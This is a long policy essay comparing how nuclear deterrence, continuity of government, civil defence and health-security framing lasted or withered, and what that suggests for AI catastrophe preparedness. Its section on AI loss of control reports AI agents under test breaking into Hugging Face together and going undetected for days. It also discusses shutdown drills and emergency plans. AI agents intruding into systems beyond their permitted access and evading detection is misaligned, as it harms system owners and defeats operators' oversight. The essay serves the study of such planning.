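Fear of a visible enemy originally drove much of the commitment to nuclear deterrence. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan (1986) made the admittedly crude generalisation that supporters of nuclear weapons tended to fear the Soviets more than nuclear war, while the reverse was true of opponents. If he was right, the Soviet threat justified the budget, and fear of nuclear war mostly counted against it. The nearest equivalent for AI is a rival state, but fear of a rival is a reason to build stronger systems faster. A system that might one day escape its developers' control is a much less visible threat to voters.

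Permanent organisations kept the forces going when there was no clear enemy. CBO's estimate includes $193 billion over the decade for weapons laboratories and supporting activities that are not tied to any particular weapon. Every administration from Clinton's to Biden's published a review of nuclear policy, so each had to say what it would do with the forces it had inherited. These organisations can influence policy well beyond defence. Cox (2016) argues that Britain's attachment to civil nuclear power can be fully explained only by considering the government's wish to keep the skills needed for nuclear submarines, a motive missing from the literature on British energy policy. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear routines give states a stable sense of who they are, which makes the routines harder to abandon. Several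 governments have institutes that test AI models, but these are young and have no ageing equipment that each new government must decide whether to replace.

Contracts and bases give members of Congress a reason to defend nuclear forces whatever they think about deterrence. The Sentinel missile programme would refurbish or replace 450 silos and 45 launch control centres, most of them in Montana, North Dakota and Wyoming, and senators from those states have long worked together to protect the missiles. The Pentagon also had strategic reasons to keep Sentinel, so its survival does not prove that local interests were decisive. Data centres and chip factories also bring investment to many districts, but they create a constituency for building AI. Safety testing employs few people in few places, and no senator depends on it politically.

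Secrecy also protects the budget. War plans are classified, so most legislators and nearly all voters cannot check whether the requirement is too high. Even specialists may stop looking. Beaumont, at the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs, notes that after the Cold War security scholars turned to studying how to stop other countries from acquiring the bomb and largely ignored how the great powers maintained their own. In AI, companies hold many of the important secrets. For example, Anthropic redacted evidence in METR's report. A government could classify its own AI programme and so shield it from budget cuts, but that would also keep out the researchers best placed to notice that the programme was working on the wrong problem.

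Alliance promises make nuclear cuts difficult abroad as well as at home. The United States keeps nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey and has promised to use its arsenal to defend other allies (Mian and Pelopidas, 2022). A president who cut the forces sharply would have to reassure all of them, and some might want bombs of their own. The promises also create pressure for more weapons, since an ally may doubt that the United States would risk an American city for a European one. No treaty yet obliges one state to protect another from AI catastrophe. A promise to share test results or defensive tools could play a similar role, though an ally would lose less if that promise lapsed.

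### Benefits now, costs later

Nuclear forces pass the tests of weight and persistence, but direction is harder to judge. Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, has argued for almost two decades that deterrence favours people alive now over those who come later. Rendall (2007), in *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, accepts for the sake of argument that nuclear weapons make major war less likely. But if states rely on them forever, he says, a catastrophic nuclear war will almost certainly come eventually. In his view, deterrence then gives the present generation "a better chance of dying in bed" and leaves the survivors of that war to deal with the aftermath.

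Rendall (2022) uses the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's term "front-loaded good" for deterrence, as for fossil fuel. States with nuclear weapons immediately gain status and what they believe is a lower risk of conventional war. Most of the expected harm falls on later generations, partly because the war will probably happen after today's leaders are dead and partly because the damage would last so long. Rendall points out that if the Soviet Union had conquered the United States, communist rule might have lasted a few decades, whereas the effects of a large nuclear war could be permanent. Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, concludes that future generations would be the largest group of victims.

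The argument depends on the yearly chance of war. Rendall thinks it is closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. The table assumes the chance stays the same every year.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 75 years without one | Chance of one in the next 50 years | Chance of one in the next 500 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47% | 39% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 93% | 5% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 0.5% | 5% |

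Rendall's claim that nuclear war is nearly certain in the long run is sound if the risk is 1% a year. At 0.01%, war would become nearly certain only after many thousands of years, and he concedes that new technology or politics might remove the danger first. The table also supports his answer to the strategy scholars Kenneth Waltz and Lawrence Freedman, who treated the decades without nuclear war since 1945 as evidence that deterrence is reliable. Even at 1% a year, 75 peaceful years are about as likely as not, so we cannot tell from the record whether deterrence is fairly dangerous or very safe.

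As deterrence lowers the yearly chance of nuclear war, a larger share of the remaining risk falls on people who had no say in the policy, and officeholders have less reason to look for an alternative. At a yearly chance of 1%, war has a 39% chance of happening within fifty years, while many of the people who chose deterrence are still alive. At 0.1%, it has a 5% chance. An AI policy that made catastrophe rare but never impossible would have the same effect.

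### Expecting nuclear war and worrying about inflation

Nuclear war is a standard example of what the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener calls the tragedy of the uncommons. CSER's *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a page on a lecture Wiener gave for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, describes how people misjudge and mismanage rare catastrophes. It treats this as a separate problem from the better-known tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each of them gains by taking more, but can learn from the damage and agree on limits. The public often worries more than experts do about ordinary risks, but Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, expects it to worry less than experts do about rare catastrophes. He thinks the best argument for acting in advance is that societies cannot learn about such disasters by experience.

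Rendall's survey evidence suggests that people can believe in such a danger and still put it aside. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put their chance of being affected by a nuclear attack during their lifetimes at close to 50%. In mid-2022, a few months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they named inflation as the country's most serious problem by a wide margin. The pattern was similar in the 1980s. The psychologist Susan Fiske calculated from polls in that decade that Americans gave themselves about one chance in three of dying in a nuclear attack. Yet few of them considered nuclear war one of the country's most important problems, except for a few years in the middle of the decade. When Howard Schuman and colleagues asked why, people most often replied that nuclear war was a worry for the distant future, while unemployment and inflation were problems now. Others said they could do nothing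 about nuclear war.

In a 1988 University of New Hampshire study, 44% of students thought the chance of nuclear war before 2000 was at least 50%. Only 12% were involved in arms race issues, although more than half were active in other causes.

Polls may overstate how much people worry. Rendall notes that the 2018 figures probably include fear of terrorism, and that the questions may raise anxiety. In a European survey, 80% at least partly agreed that the prospect of nuclear war frightened them, but 39% at least partly agreed that they had never seriously worried about it. The 61% of Americans who told pollsters that AI threatens humanity's future may be no more preoccupied with AI than those Europeans were with nuclear war.

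For nuclear weapons, these habits of mind affect what governments buy. In surveys, Americans and Russians say they want all countries to disarm together, but they doubt it can happen and blame other countries for the failure. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack are more in favor of keeping nuclear weapons. Public fear therefore supports the arsenal, while the danger that deterrence might fail gets much less attention. Rendall observes that Russia and the United States have not taken even modest steps, such as removing missiles from high alert.

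The record on treaties is similar. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, has expired, leaving the two countries without such limits for the first time in more than fifty years. *Scientists must step up to avert a nuclear breakout* (2026), an article by the head of Pugwash, an international scientists' organisation, deplores the lack of public discussion about this. Some of the budget does go directly to preventing a mistaken war. CBO counts $154 billion over the decade for command, communications and early warning, whose tasks include ruling out false alarms. But CBO's overall total leaves out arms control and efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so it can't be used to compare spending on those with spending on weapons.

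### The arsenal as the remedy

Deterrence theorists argue that paying for nuclear weapons is itself a way to reduce the danger, much as building a levee reduces the danger of floods. In their view, the weapons make leaders cautious about any conflict that might escalate, which also removes much of the incentive for conventional war between nuclear states. In *Nuclear Ethics Revisited*, Joseph Nye, who wrote an influential book on nuclear ethics in 1986, credits deterrence with contributing to the longest period without war between great powers since the modern state emerged. He also notes that far fewer countries have the bomb than President Kennedy feared.

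This is a serious reply, and Rendall accepts part of it, since he too thinks deterrence may well make major war less frequent. But the peace since 1945 is weaker evidence for this than it looks. He cites an average of about two great-power wars a century in the modern era, and at that rate a 75-year gap would occur by chance about 22% of the time.

Even if the arsenal prevents wars, it makes any war that happens much worse. Suppose that without nuclear weapons the great powers would fight twice a century, and that deterrence reduces this to one war in a thousand years. Wars become twenty times rarer, so deterrence lowers the expected harm only if a nuclear war is less than twenty times as bad as a conventional one. Someone who counts only the deaths in the first weeks might accept that trade-off, but someone who also counts the generations that would inherit a ruined climate, or would never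 be born, almost certainly would not. Unlike a levee, the arsenal could also cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) cites decades of human mistakes and technical failures, including near misses and lost bombs, and points out that leaders may have only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real.

The reply also justifies having some arsenal without settling its size. Rendall argued in 2007 that much smaller forces should be just as stable. More recently he has suggested that states study forms of deterrence that would avoid a nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause. In the earlier formula, this means questioning the 200 warheads that planners wanted to reach their targets, which is a fixed input to the procurement system.

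### Locked in before the danger was agreed

Governments might have made that bargain differently if they had agreed on the danger at the start. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (Rendall, *European Journal of International Relations*, 2026) explains why they did not. In April 1945, nearly three months before the first test, the war secretary Henry Stimson told President Truman that the bomb might completely destroy modern civilisation (Weiner, *The Ethics of Choosing Deterrence*, 2023). Leading scientists and many politicians called for international control of atomic energy, but the effort failed. Truman was only half persuaded, according to Rendall, and Stalin seems never to have considered international control.

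By the time most people accepted the danger, armed forces, alliances and military doctrine had grown up around the bomb. This is the Collingridge dilemma, in which people cannot foresee a technology's harms while it is still easy to change, and by the time the harms are obvious it has become hard to change, a stage called technological lock-in. Moral judgments adapted as well. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted deterrence only as a "transitional strategy" on the way to disarmament, as Sagan recalls in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*. More than forty years later, the United States is building submarines that will be in service for decades.

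A commitment that lasts may do so because each new government examines it and agrees, or because it has become too hard to abandon. Budget figures look the same in both cases. If AI policy is to last as long as deterrence has, it therefore matters which parts would be hard to reverse. Rules that require developers to prove their systems safe would be worth locking in. Dependence on AI systems would repeat the nuclear pattern, and it could happen first, since companies can install AI across an economy while experts still disagree about the danger.

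Rendall thinks the pattern is likely to apply to climate engineering but only possibly to AI. His reservation rests on a distinction the philosopher Nick Bostrom draws. Nuclear war is a *state risk*, which grows the longer the dangerous situation lasts. Many people regard superintelligent AI as a *transition risk*, a single passage that humanity either survives or does not. If developers give such systems goals that fit human interests, the danger is over.

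Rendall doubts that the matter is so simple, because controlling AI may be slow and messy and a solution may not last. He also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, but the top rung kills everyone, and nobody knows which one it is. Each step may seem safe enough to take, just as each year of nuclear deterrence does.

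If AI is a state risk, a permanent budget like the nuclear one makes sense, provided it pays for safety, but if AI is a transition risk, the money has to arrive before the transition. The first Sentinel missiles were due in 2029, nine years after the programme's baseline cost estimate, and will now be several years late. An AI safety programme that took as long could easily miss the period when it was needed.

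## Continuity of government and civil defence

Nuclear forces exist to prevent an attack, but from the early 1950s American officials also prepared for one in case deterrence failed. *Continuity of government* keeps a lawful, working government in place after a catastrophe, while *civil defence* protects the population with warnings, evacuation and shelters. Both programmes responded to the same Soviet threat, and presidents justified both as necessary for national survival. Successive presidents have maintained continuity of government for seventy years, but Congress had largely given up on sheltering citizens within fifteen years.

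### How a government plans to survive

If an attack destroys much of the capital, someone must still have the legal power to act, a place to work and a way to reach everyone else. An order of succession lists who takes over each office if its holder dies or cannot communicate. A delegation of authority lets a deputy or a regional official make particular decisions without waiting for a superior. Agencies also prepare alternate sites, protect the records they would need and maintain communications that should still work if their headquarters is lost. If nobody at headquarters can work, staff in another city take over, which planners call devolution.

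The *Federal Continuity Directive* (2024), from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), contains the current rules for the executive branch. It requires each agency to make a senior official accountable for each function that the agency must keep running or quickly resume, including planning and budgeting for it. Another official, of at least assistant secretary rank, coordinates the agency's plans and meets the deputy secretary at least once a quarter.

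Agencies also rehearse their continuity plans. In March 2026 the Los Angeles district of the Army Corps of Engineers practised moving its command to Phoenix, in a type of emergency exercise it must hold every year. Many members of its crisis team were new, according to *LA District sharpens crisis response skills in continuity exercise* (DeDeaux, 2026). People who had no part in writing the plan learn it through these yearly exercises, which helps explain how continuity planning survives changes of staff and government.

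The Congressional Research Service's *National Continuity Policy* (2007) traces US continuity planning to a relocation plan that President Eisenhower's National Security Council issued in 1955. That June, Eisenhower and thousands of officials left Washington for emergency sites in an exercise called Operation Alert. Kennedy, Nixon, Carter, Reagan, both Bushes and Clinton all issued directives that dealt, or probably dealt, with continuity. Reagan's 1988 executive order required every department to provide for succession, delegation of authority, safekeeping of records and emergency operations. George W. Bush's 2007 directive added eight "national essential functions", beginning with the continued functioning of all three branches of government, and required annual tests.

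President Obama replaced Bush's directive in 2016 with Presidential Policy Directive 40. Army officials still cited the new directive as binding in 2026, during Donald Trump's second term. The wording has also changed little. A Clinton-era circular published by the Federation of American Scientists calls for a "comprehensive and effective program", and Bush's directive for a "comprehensive and effective continuity capability".

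Bush's directive told agencies to base their readiness on both the probability and the consequences of an attack or other incident, whereas planning for nuclear forces leaves out the probability of war. The directive also required essential functions to continue "under all conditions", so agencies could prepare less for an unlikely incident but still had to prepare for it.

Continuity planning still depends on annual funding. During a partial shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security in February 2026, FEMA suspended some staff in its continuity office and postponed exercises. An internal email warned that a national emergency during the shutdown would put continuity at greater risk, according to El Nuevo Día's *"Significativamente limitada" la capacidad de FEMA de responder a una emergencia nacional* (2026), which relays a Washington Post report. The department's spokeswoman replied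 that travel essential to national security was continuing.

### The activation on 11 September 2001

The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the first known activation of these plans in a real emergency. The 9/11 Commission found that the White House asked for continuity measures at 9:59 that morning, 22 minutes after a hijacked plane hit the Pentagon. Vice President Dick Cheney worked from a shelter beneath the White House. President Bush flew from Florida to air bases in Louisiana and Nebraska before returning to Washington that evening.

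Communications and delegation caused the most trouble. Bush told the Commission that his line to the shelter kept cutting out. Cheney authorised fighter pilots to shoot down hijacked airliners and said that Bush had approved this in an earlier call, but the Commission found no documentary evidence of that call. The last hijacked plane had already crashed when Cheney gave the authorisation. If it had still been flying, pilots might have acted on an order that nobody could later prove Bush had approved.

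Some of the arrangements lasted for months. In March 2002 the Washington Post reported that about a hundred senior civilian officials were taking turns living and working at two secret sites outside the capital. This protected the executive branch's ability to govern, but Tom Daschle, then leader of the Senate, said nobody had told him about it.

### Shelters for the population

President Truman argued for civil defence in terms of survival. In his *Letter to the Speaker Proposing an Accelerated Civil Defense Program* (Truman, 1951), he warned of "a sudden devastating attack at any time on our major cities" and asked Congress for $535 million, but conceded that complete protection was impossible.

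Truman created the Federal Civil Defense Administration in December 1950. According to TIME's *Civil Defense*, the agency wanted $3.1 billion, including $2 billion to help pay for shelters for 50 million people in likely target areas. That is about $40 of federal money per person. The agency would cover 54% of the cost and hoped that state and local governments would pay the rest, but the states were highly sceptical about the shelters.

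Congress gave civil defence far less money than Truman requested. TIME's *Civil Defense: Bomb Shelters Away* reported that Clarence Cannon, who ran the House appropriations committee, greeted the $535 million request with "a hoot". In November 1951 Congress provided $74,945,000, according to a note attached to the published text of Truman (1951). The following April, in remarks published by the Truman Library (1952), Truman complained that Congress had passed good civil defence legislation and then "starved" the programme. He asked for $600 million for the next year and received about $43 million.

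| Fiscal year | President | Requested | Appropriated | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 | Truman | $403 million | about $32 million | 8% |
| 1952 | Truman | $535 million | $75 million | 14% |
| 1953 | Truman | $600 million | about $43 million | 7% |
| 1962, additional request | Kennedy | $207 million | about $207 million | 100% |
| 1963 | Kennedy | $695 million | under $130 million | under 19% |

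The Truman figures add up to just under a tenth of what he requested, in line with the 10% that Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fear of Fallout* gives for 1951 to 1953. Funding remained short under Eisenhower. A history of civil defence published by ORAU, a consortium of American universities, attributes this to poor leadership, policies that changed often as weapons grew more powerful, and a defence strategy of "massive retaliation" that left little money for anything else. *Civil Defense Costs*, an official paper marked confidential, put the cost of the programme it describes at roughly $200 million a year, half of it federal.

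Kennedy briefly changed this. On 25 July 1961, during the Berlin crisis, he asked Congress for $3.454 billion in additional defence spending, including $207 million for civil defence. The civil defence money would pay to find, mark and stock shelter space in existing buildings. Congress approved it within weeks. Many people asked for advice on building shelters, and the House Committee on Government Operations warned them about "fly-by-night operators" selling useless devices.

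For the next year Kennedy requested about $695 million, much of it to help schools, hospitals and similar institutions build new shelters. Congress granted less than a fifth of that. Even the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 did not save the larger programme. The House passed a shelter bill in 1963, but a Senate subcommittee shelved it in 1964.

Civil defence also lacked a lasting legal basis. At a U.S. Senate (1968) hearing, Senator Richard Russell recalled that the armed services committee had refused in 1958 to make federal aid for local civil defence staff permanent. The authority for this aid was about to expire again, which worried mayors and governors. The bill before the committee would extend the aid to 1972 and keep its ceiling of $25 million a year.

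### Why leaders were easier to protect

The civil defence record is evidence against the idea that calling something a security threat brings money. Truman described a credible enemy with atomic bombs and the planes to deliver them, but Congress, which was paying for a much larger military, gave him a tenth of what he asked for civil defence. The same fear of attack kept a government relocation system running for decades. The system's total cost is hard to find because each agency budgets for its own continuity plans, so a comparison of the two programmes has to rest more on how long they lasted than on what they cost.

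Cost explains only part of the difference. It explains why Congress rejected shelters for everyone, which would have been very expensive and which Air & Space Forces Magazine considers clearly impossible. It does not explain why Congress cut almost everything else. The additional $207 million in 1961 was only 6% of Kennedy's new defence request, and Congress refused much smaller sums in other years. Cheaper options also existed. *Civil Defense Costs* estimates $50 million in direct costs for a plan to evacuate 170 cities, less than Congress gave civil defence in 1952.

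Doubts about whether shelters would work are a better explanation. Leaders faced the same bombs, but continuity of government needed to provide less protection than civil defence did. Suppose a shelter gives its occupants a 30% chance of surviving. If the government sends three teams to distant sites and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one team survives is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66%, and one may be enough to keep the government running. If 50 million citizens have shelters of the same quality, about 35 million of them die, which is still a national catastrophe.

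Secrecy probably helped too. The government built a bunker for Congress beneath the Greenbrier hotel in West Virginia and kept it secret for about three decades, so taxpayers could not compare it with their own lack of shelter. It closed the bunker after a newspaper exposed it in 1992, but the closure is weak evidence of public opposition, since the bunker was of little use once enemies knew where it was. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Congress debates the cost of nuclear missiles in public and still pays for them, and FEMA publishes its continuity rules.

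The number of people who had to cooperate explains more. A president can order officials to prepare alternate offices, but public shelters needed money from states and cities, which balked, and action by homeowners and employers. The Federal Civil Defense Administration's status report for the end of 1953, *The Civil Defense Program*, has separate headings for wardens, police, rescue, transport, welfare and large workplaces. Evacuation needed whole cities to cooperate, because officials wanted two practice alerts a year, each of which would cost wages and output. Kennedy's two requests fit this explanation. Congress paid for marking and stocking existing buildings, which federal officials could largely organise, but not for thousands of institutions to build new shelters. The Berlin crisis had eased by the time of the second request, so reduced alarm may account for some of the difference.

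Continuity of government also gained strong support because deterrence depended on it. A threat to retaliate is credible only if someone with authority will be alive to order it. Shelters had no such role in the main strategy, though their advocates tried to give them one. Millard Caldwell, who ran civil defence, told Congress that a million casualties could destroy "the very will to fight and win". He was arguing for protecting citizens partly because they would help win a war, but legislators who thought that bombers would prevent the war had little reason to pay for shelters as well.

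Some legislators considered an attack too unlikely. An encyclopedia entry on the *Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950* describes resistance to building shelters for the "mere possibility" of nuclear war, alongside a wish to cut spending and unease about a military role in civilian life. The programme came to centre on education because it was cheap. Security framing is supposed to overcome this ordinary neglect of small probabilities, but the neglect appeared even at the height of the Cold War.

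Together, these explanations suggest that a security programme survives more easily when few people have to act, when partial success is useful and when it supports something the military already wants. None of these conditions concerns how many lives the programme would save. Continuity of government has lasted, but it aims to preserve the state's ability to act, which benefits citizens only if the state then helps them.

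### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Planning for an AI emergency is at a much earlier stage. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI describes loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that the term already appears in a California law, a US Senate bill and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, although policymakers lack a shared definition precise enough to act on. The California law, Senate Bill 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. This gives the office a formal role, but mostly in receiving information.

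In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran what it called the first federal tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours talking through an imagined cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system, according to HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise*. They did not practise dealing with an AI system that had escaped its operators.

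*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), published the following month, does treat loss of control as one of three scenarios the federal government should prepare for. It takes its approach from fields such as counter-terrorism and pandemic planning, where officials prepare without knowing what form a threat will take or when it will come.

RAND, a research institute that often advises the US government, has gone further in rehearsing such an emergency. In its exercises, participants act as the president's senior security advisers and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Participants wanted rapid analysis of AI and cyber events, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed response plan to be in place before such a crisis. A government with a working equivalent of the continuity system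 would already have the plan. Another RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), also urges governments and developers to build stronger safety cultures and make systems secure by design.

Later assessments found many of the same gaps. In November 2025 the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) called the Trump administration's AI Action Plan an ambitious foundation but said it left open who would carry it out and under what authority. Gruetzemacher (2026) observes that much research covers preventing loss of control but very little covers what to do afterwards. His framework divides the work into response (containing the system and ending the threat) and resilience (preparing institutions and infrastructure to limit the damage).

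China may have a better starting point. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) points out that the country has had a unified emergency management system since the early 2000s. Its cybersecurity standards committee's official AI safety framework acknowledges loss of control as a risk and calls for agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks. But a call for guidelines is not a plan, and it is uncertain how well a system built for floods and epidemics would handle an AI spreading across networks.

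The danger became less hypothetical in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hindustan Times reported that the intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside the company only on 19 July. Continuity plans assume that officials will know when an emergency has begun, but an AI emergency might be well advanced before anyone could activate a plan.

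On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to make recommendations. Clayton's priorities include how companies report incidents and how industry and government respond to them, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from RedState, a partisan source that supports the administration, reports that the group has also asked the president's science advisers to examine "model control and accountability".

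Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports Democratic criticism that the task force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The criticism is fair, but congressional authority does little by itself to guarantee that a strategy lasts. Civil defence withered despite an act of Congress, while continuity of government has relied mainly on presidential directives. The directives lasted because they gave every agency a named official, a planning duty and a yearly exercise. The task force has none of these for AI so far.

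| | Continuity of government | Civil defence | AI loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Presidential directives binding executive agencies | Act of Congress, with some powers that expired | Temporary task force and scattered reporting duties |
| Funding | Each agency budgets for its own plans | Annual requests that Congress usually cut | No published budget for a federal response |
| Rehearsal | Every year | Public drills until the early 1960s | Occasional exercises, mainly on cyberattacks |

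Federal rehearsals still concentrate on cyber incidents. Michael Duffy, the government's acting chief information security officer, said in October that his counterparts across government were preparing for their second joint tabletop exercise. MeriTalk's *Federal CISO* quotes him as saying that agencies "don't have the time to quickly pivot when something happens". Cyber plans make sense as a starting point, because a runaway AI system would probably act through computer networks, but they are still changing. CISA released a draft update of the national cyber incident plan in December 2024, and according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience*, a later presidential review of emergency policies was likely to affect it.

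Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have begun their own exercises, working through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, power or water supplies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, which relays a report by Axios. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company does not treat such scenarios as inevitable. The planning also covers how to educate Congress after a major incident, when legislators might try to slow or stop AI development. Companies have legitimate reasons to prepare for that conversation, but their interests then differ from the public's, and a government-led exercise would be more likely to examine whether a shutdown was the right response.

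In November 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* made a more modest proposal. It recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its AI agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing. It also recommends testing agents in teams as well as singly, since the agents in the Hugging Face attack had worked together. Like a continuity exercise, the drill is cheap and repeatable, and a single organisation can run it.

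An AI emergency also poses a problem of authority that continuity planners have mostly avoided. A president can pass control of a department to a successor because the department belongs to the government, but the most advanced AI systems belong to companies, and the computers running them may be in several countries. After Anthropic's agents submitted incomplete visa applications through a State Department website, the government "immediately told" the company to help fix the problem, according to Clayton. That works when the incident is small and the company cooperates. A plan for a severe incident would have to name the official who can order a shutdown, the deputy who takes over if that official is unreachable, and the companies that must obey. It would also need communications that do not rely on the affected networks.

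The history of civil defence suggests that governments will find the shutdown procedure in such a plan easier to maintain than measures to keep hospitals, water and power running for the whole population. A shutdown procedure involves a few developers, data centre operators and officials, who could practise it each year. Keeping essential services running would require thousands of organisations to pay for backup equipment and staff training every year, for an emergency that most of them have never seen. Without separate funding and duties for that work, a government could become quite good at protecting its own networks while offering the public only advice.

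## What the security label did for health and climate policy

Since the late 1990s, politicians have presented viruses and climate change as security threats in the hope of winning attention and money. Unlike the Soviet Union, these threats have no bombers or missiles for analysts to count and no intentions to study. The results for HIV/AIDS, biodefence, pandemic influenza and climate change are the closest available evidence of what the security label might do for AI catastrophe.

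### HIV/AIDS at the Security Council

*The HIV/AIDS - National Security Nexus* (Feldbaum, 2009) reports that American intelligence agencies assessed AIDS in sub-Saharan Africa as early as 1987. For years, however, health ministries and aid organisations handled the issue. In January 2000 the Clinton administration helped bring AIDS before the UN Security Council, a discussion that *The Politics of PEPFAR* (2007) calls unprecedented. The same year President Clinton announced that the United States would treat the disease as a threat to its national security.

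The UN Security Council accepted a cautious version of the claim. Its *Resolution 1308 (2000)* states that the HIV/AIDS pandemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The first four of the resolution's six operative paragraphs concern peacekeepers and their training, testing and treatment. It provides no money and does not require anyone to provide treatment. When the Council returned to the subject in 2011, it again tied its action to peacekeeping missions (United Nations, 2011).

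American funding for AIDS programmes abroad grew slowly. A law that Clinton signed in 2000 authorised $450 million. Early in 2001 Colin Powell, the new secretary of state, told the health secretary that AIDS was a national security matter, and he recalled that President George W. Bush agreed at once. But little happened at first, according to the New York Times' *In Global Battle on AIDS, Bush Creates Legacy* (2008). The head of the US aid agency argued against sending AIDS drugs to Africa, partly on the ground that patients there did not know enough about clocks to take them on time.

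The large sums came in 2003, two and a half years after the resolution. In his State of the Union address that January, Bush asked for $15 billion over five years, nearly $10 billion of it new, for the President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR). Congress passed a law authorising the programme in May. KFF, an American health policy research organisation, reports in its fact sheet *The U.S. President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief (PEPFAR)* (2026) that American spending on HIV programmes in other countries rose from $822 million in 2003 to a peak of $5.0 billion in 2010.

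PEPFAR has also lasted. Congress has renewed it four times, and the 2026 figure for the same programmes was $4.7 billion, close to the peak in cash terms, though inflation has reduced what it buys. The commitment has weakened since 2024, when the programme became part of the dispute over abortion and Congress renewed it for only one year. The second Trump administration then froze foreign aid, cancelled some HIV programmes and announced that it would reduce funding over time. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pushes back on claims that cuts to global HIV program* reports that Congress rejected the administration's request for a cut in 2026. But the House's spending bill for 2027 would reduce bilateral funding by 8%, according to the Bush Center's *Global Health Update* (2026).

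Most of the money went to fighting HIV itself. In 2024 PEPFAR supported treatment for 20.6 million people, and it claims to have saved about 26 million lives. Domestic politics still distorted some of the spending. Congress required that at least a third of prevention money be spent promoting sexual abstinence. The administration at first paid only for brand-name drugs, although generic versions cost a third as much or less, and PEPFAR bought few generics until the end of 2005.

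### Whether the label brought the money

In *PEPFAR*, published in December 2025, Andrews argues that the programme "emerged from the securitization of health", drawing on public documents and interviews with 14 people, including ambassadors, scientists and security strategists. Security plausibly played a role through the anthrax attacks of 2001. After someone posted anthrax spores to American offices, officials worried about the price and supply of the antibiotic used to treat anthrax, and this opened a wider discussion of access to drugs. But Andrews also lists the SARS outbreak of April 2003 among the catalysts. Bush had announced PEPFAR three months earlier, so SARS could not have prompted the proposal, though it could have helped the bill through Congress. Andrews found some interviewees through others, a method that tends to reach people who remember events in the same way. Andrews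 also reports that a moral imperative drove Bush's decision.

Feldbaum, who interviewed 27 people for a doctoral thesis, finds clear benefits where policymakers framed HIV/AIDS as a direct threat to national security and gave it priority. Uganda and Thailand are the early successes. However, the effect of the framing is hard to separate from the effect of the priority, because a government that prioritises a disease will probably make progress whatever it calls it. Peter Piot, who ran the UN's AIDS programme, told the Security Council in 2005 that its meetings and resolution had transformed how the world saw AIDS. He was well placed to judge, but he was also thanking people whose support he needed.

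The main evidence on the other side is that Bush moved away from the security argument as AIDS rose on his agenda, according to *The Politics of PEPFAR*. None of his major speeches on AIDS contains the word "security", and his 2002 National Security Strategy mentions the disease only in passing. He called PEPFAR "a work of mercy". The essay attributes the change partly to public opinion, since few Americans ever fully accepted that an epidemic centred in Africa endangered them.

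There were other strong causes. Drug prices had fallen sharply, and Uganda had shown that prevention could work. Conservative Christian groups joined liberal campaigners, and Jesse Helms, a senator long hostile to foreign aid, changed sides on the issue. Drug companies lobbied for the funding through two new groups. Bush's own interest also mattered. In Statecraft's *How to Save Twenty Million Lives*, a doctor who helped design the programme recalls that he and Anthony Fauci thought their work was done after a $500 million plan in 2002, until the president asked for something bigger.

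The U.S. Congress' *United States Leadership Against HIV/AIDS, Tuberculosis, and Malaria Act of 2003* describes HIV/AIDS as "a serious security issue" in its tenth finding and as "first and foremost a health problem" in its fifteenth. Legislators could vote for the law for either reason, so the text does not show which one persuaded them.

Security analysts worried most about a coming wave of HIV infection in Nigeria, Ethiopia, Russia, India and China. If their argument had shaped PEPFAR's budget, all five should have been priorities. The program's original target countries included Nigeria and Ethiopia, which already had large epidemics, but left out the other three.

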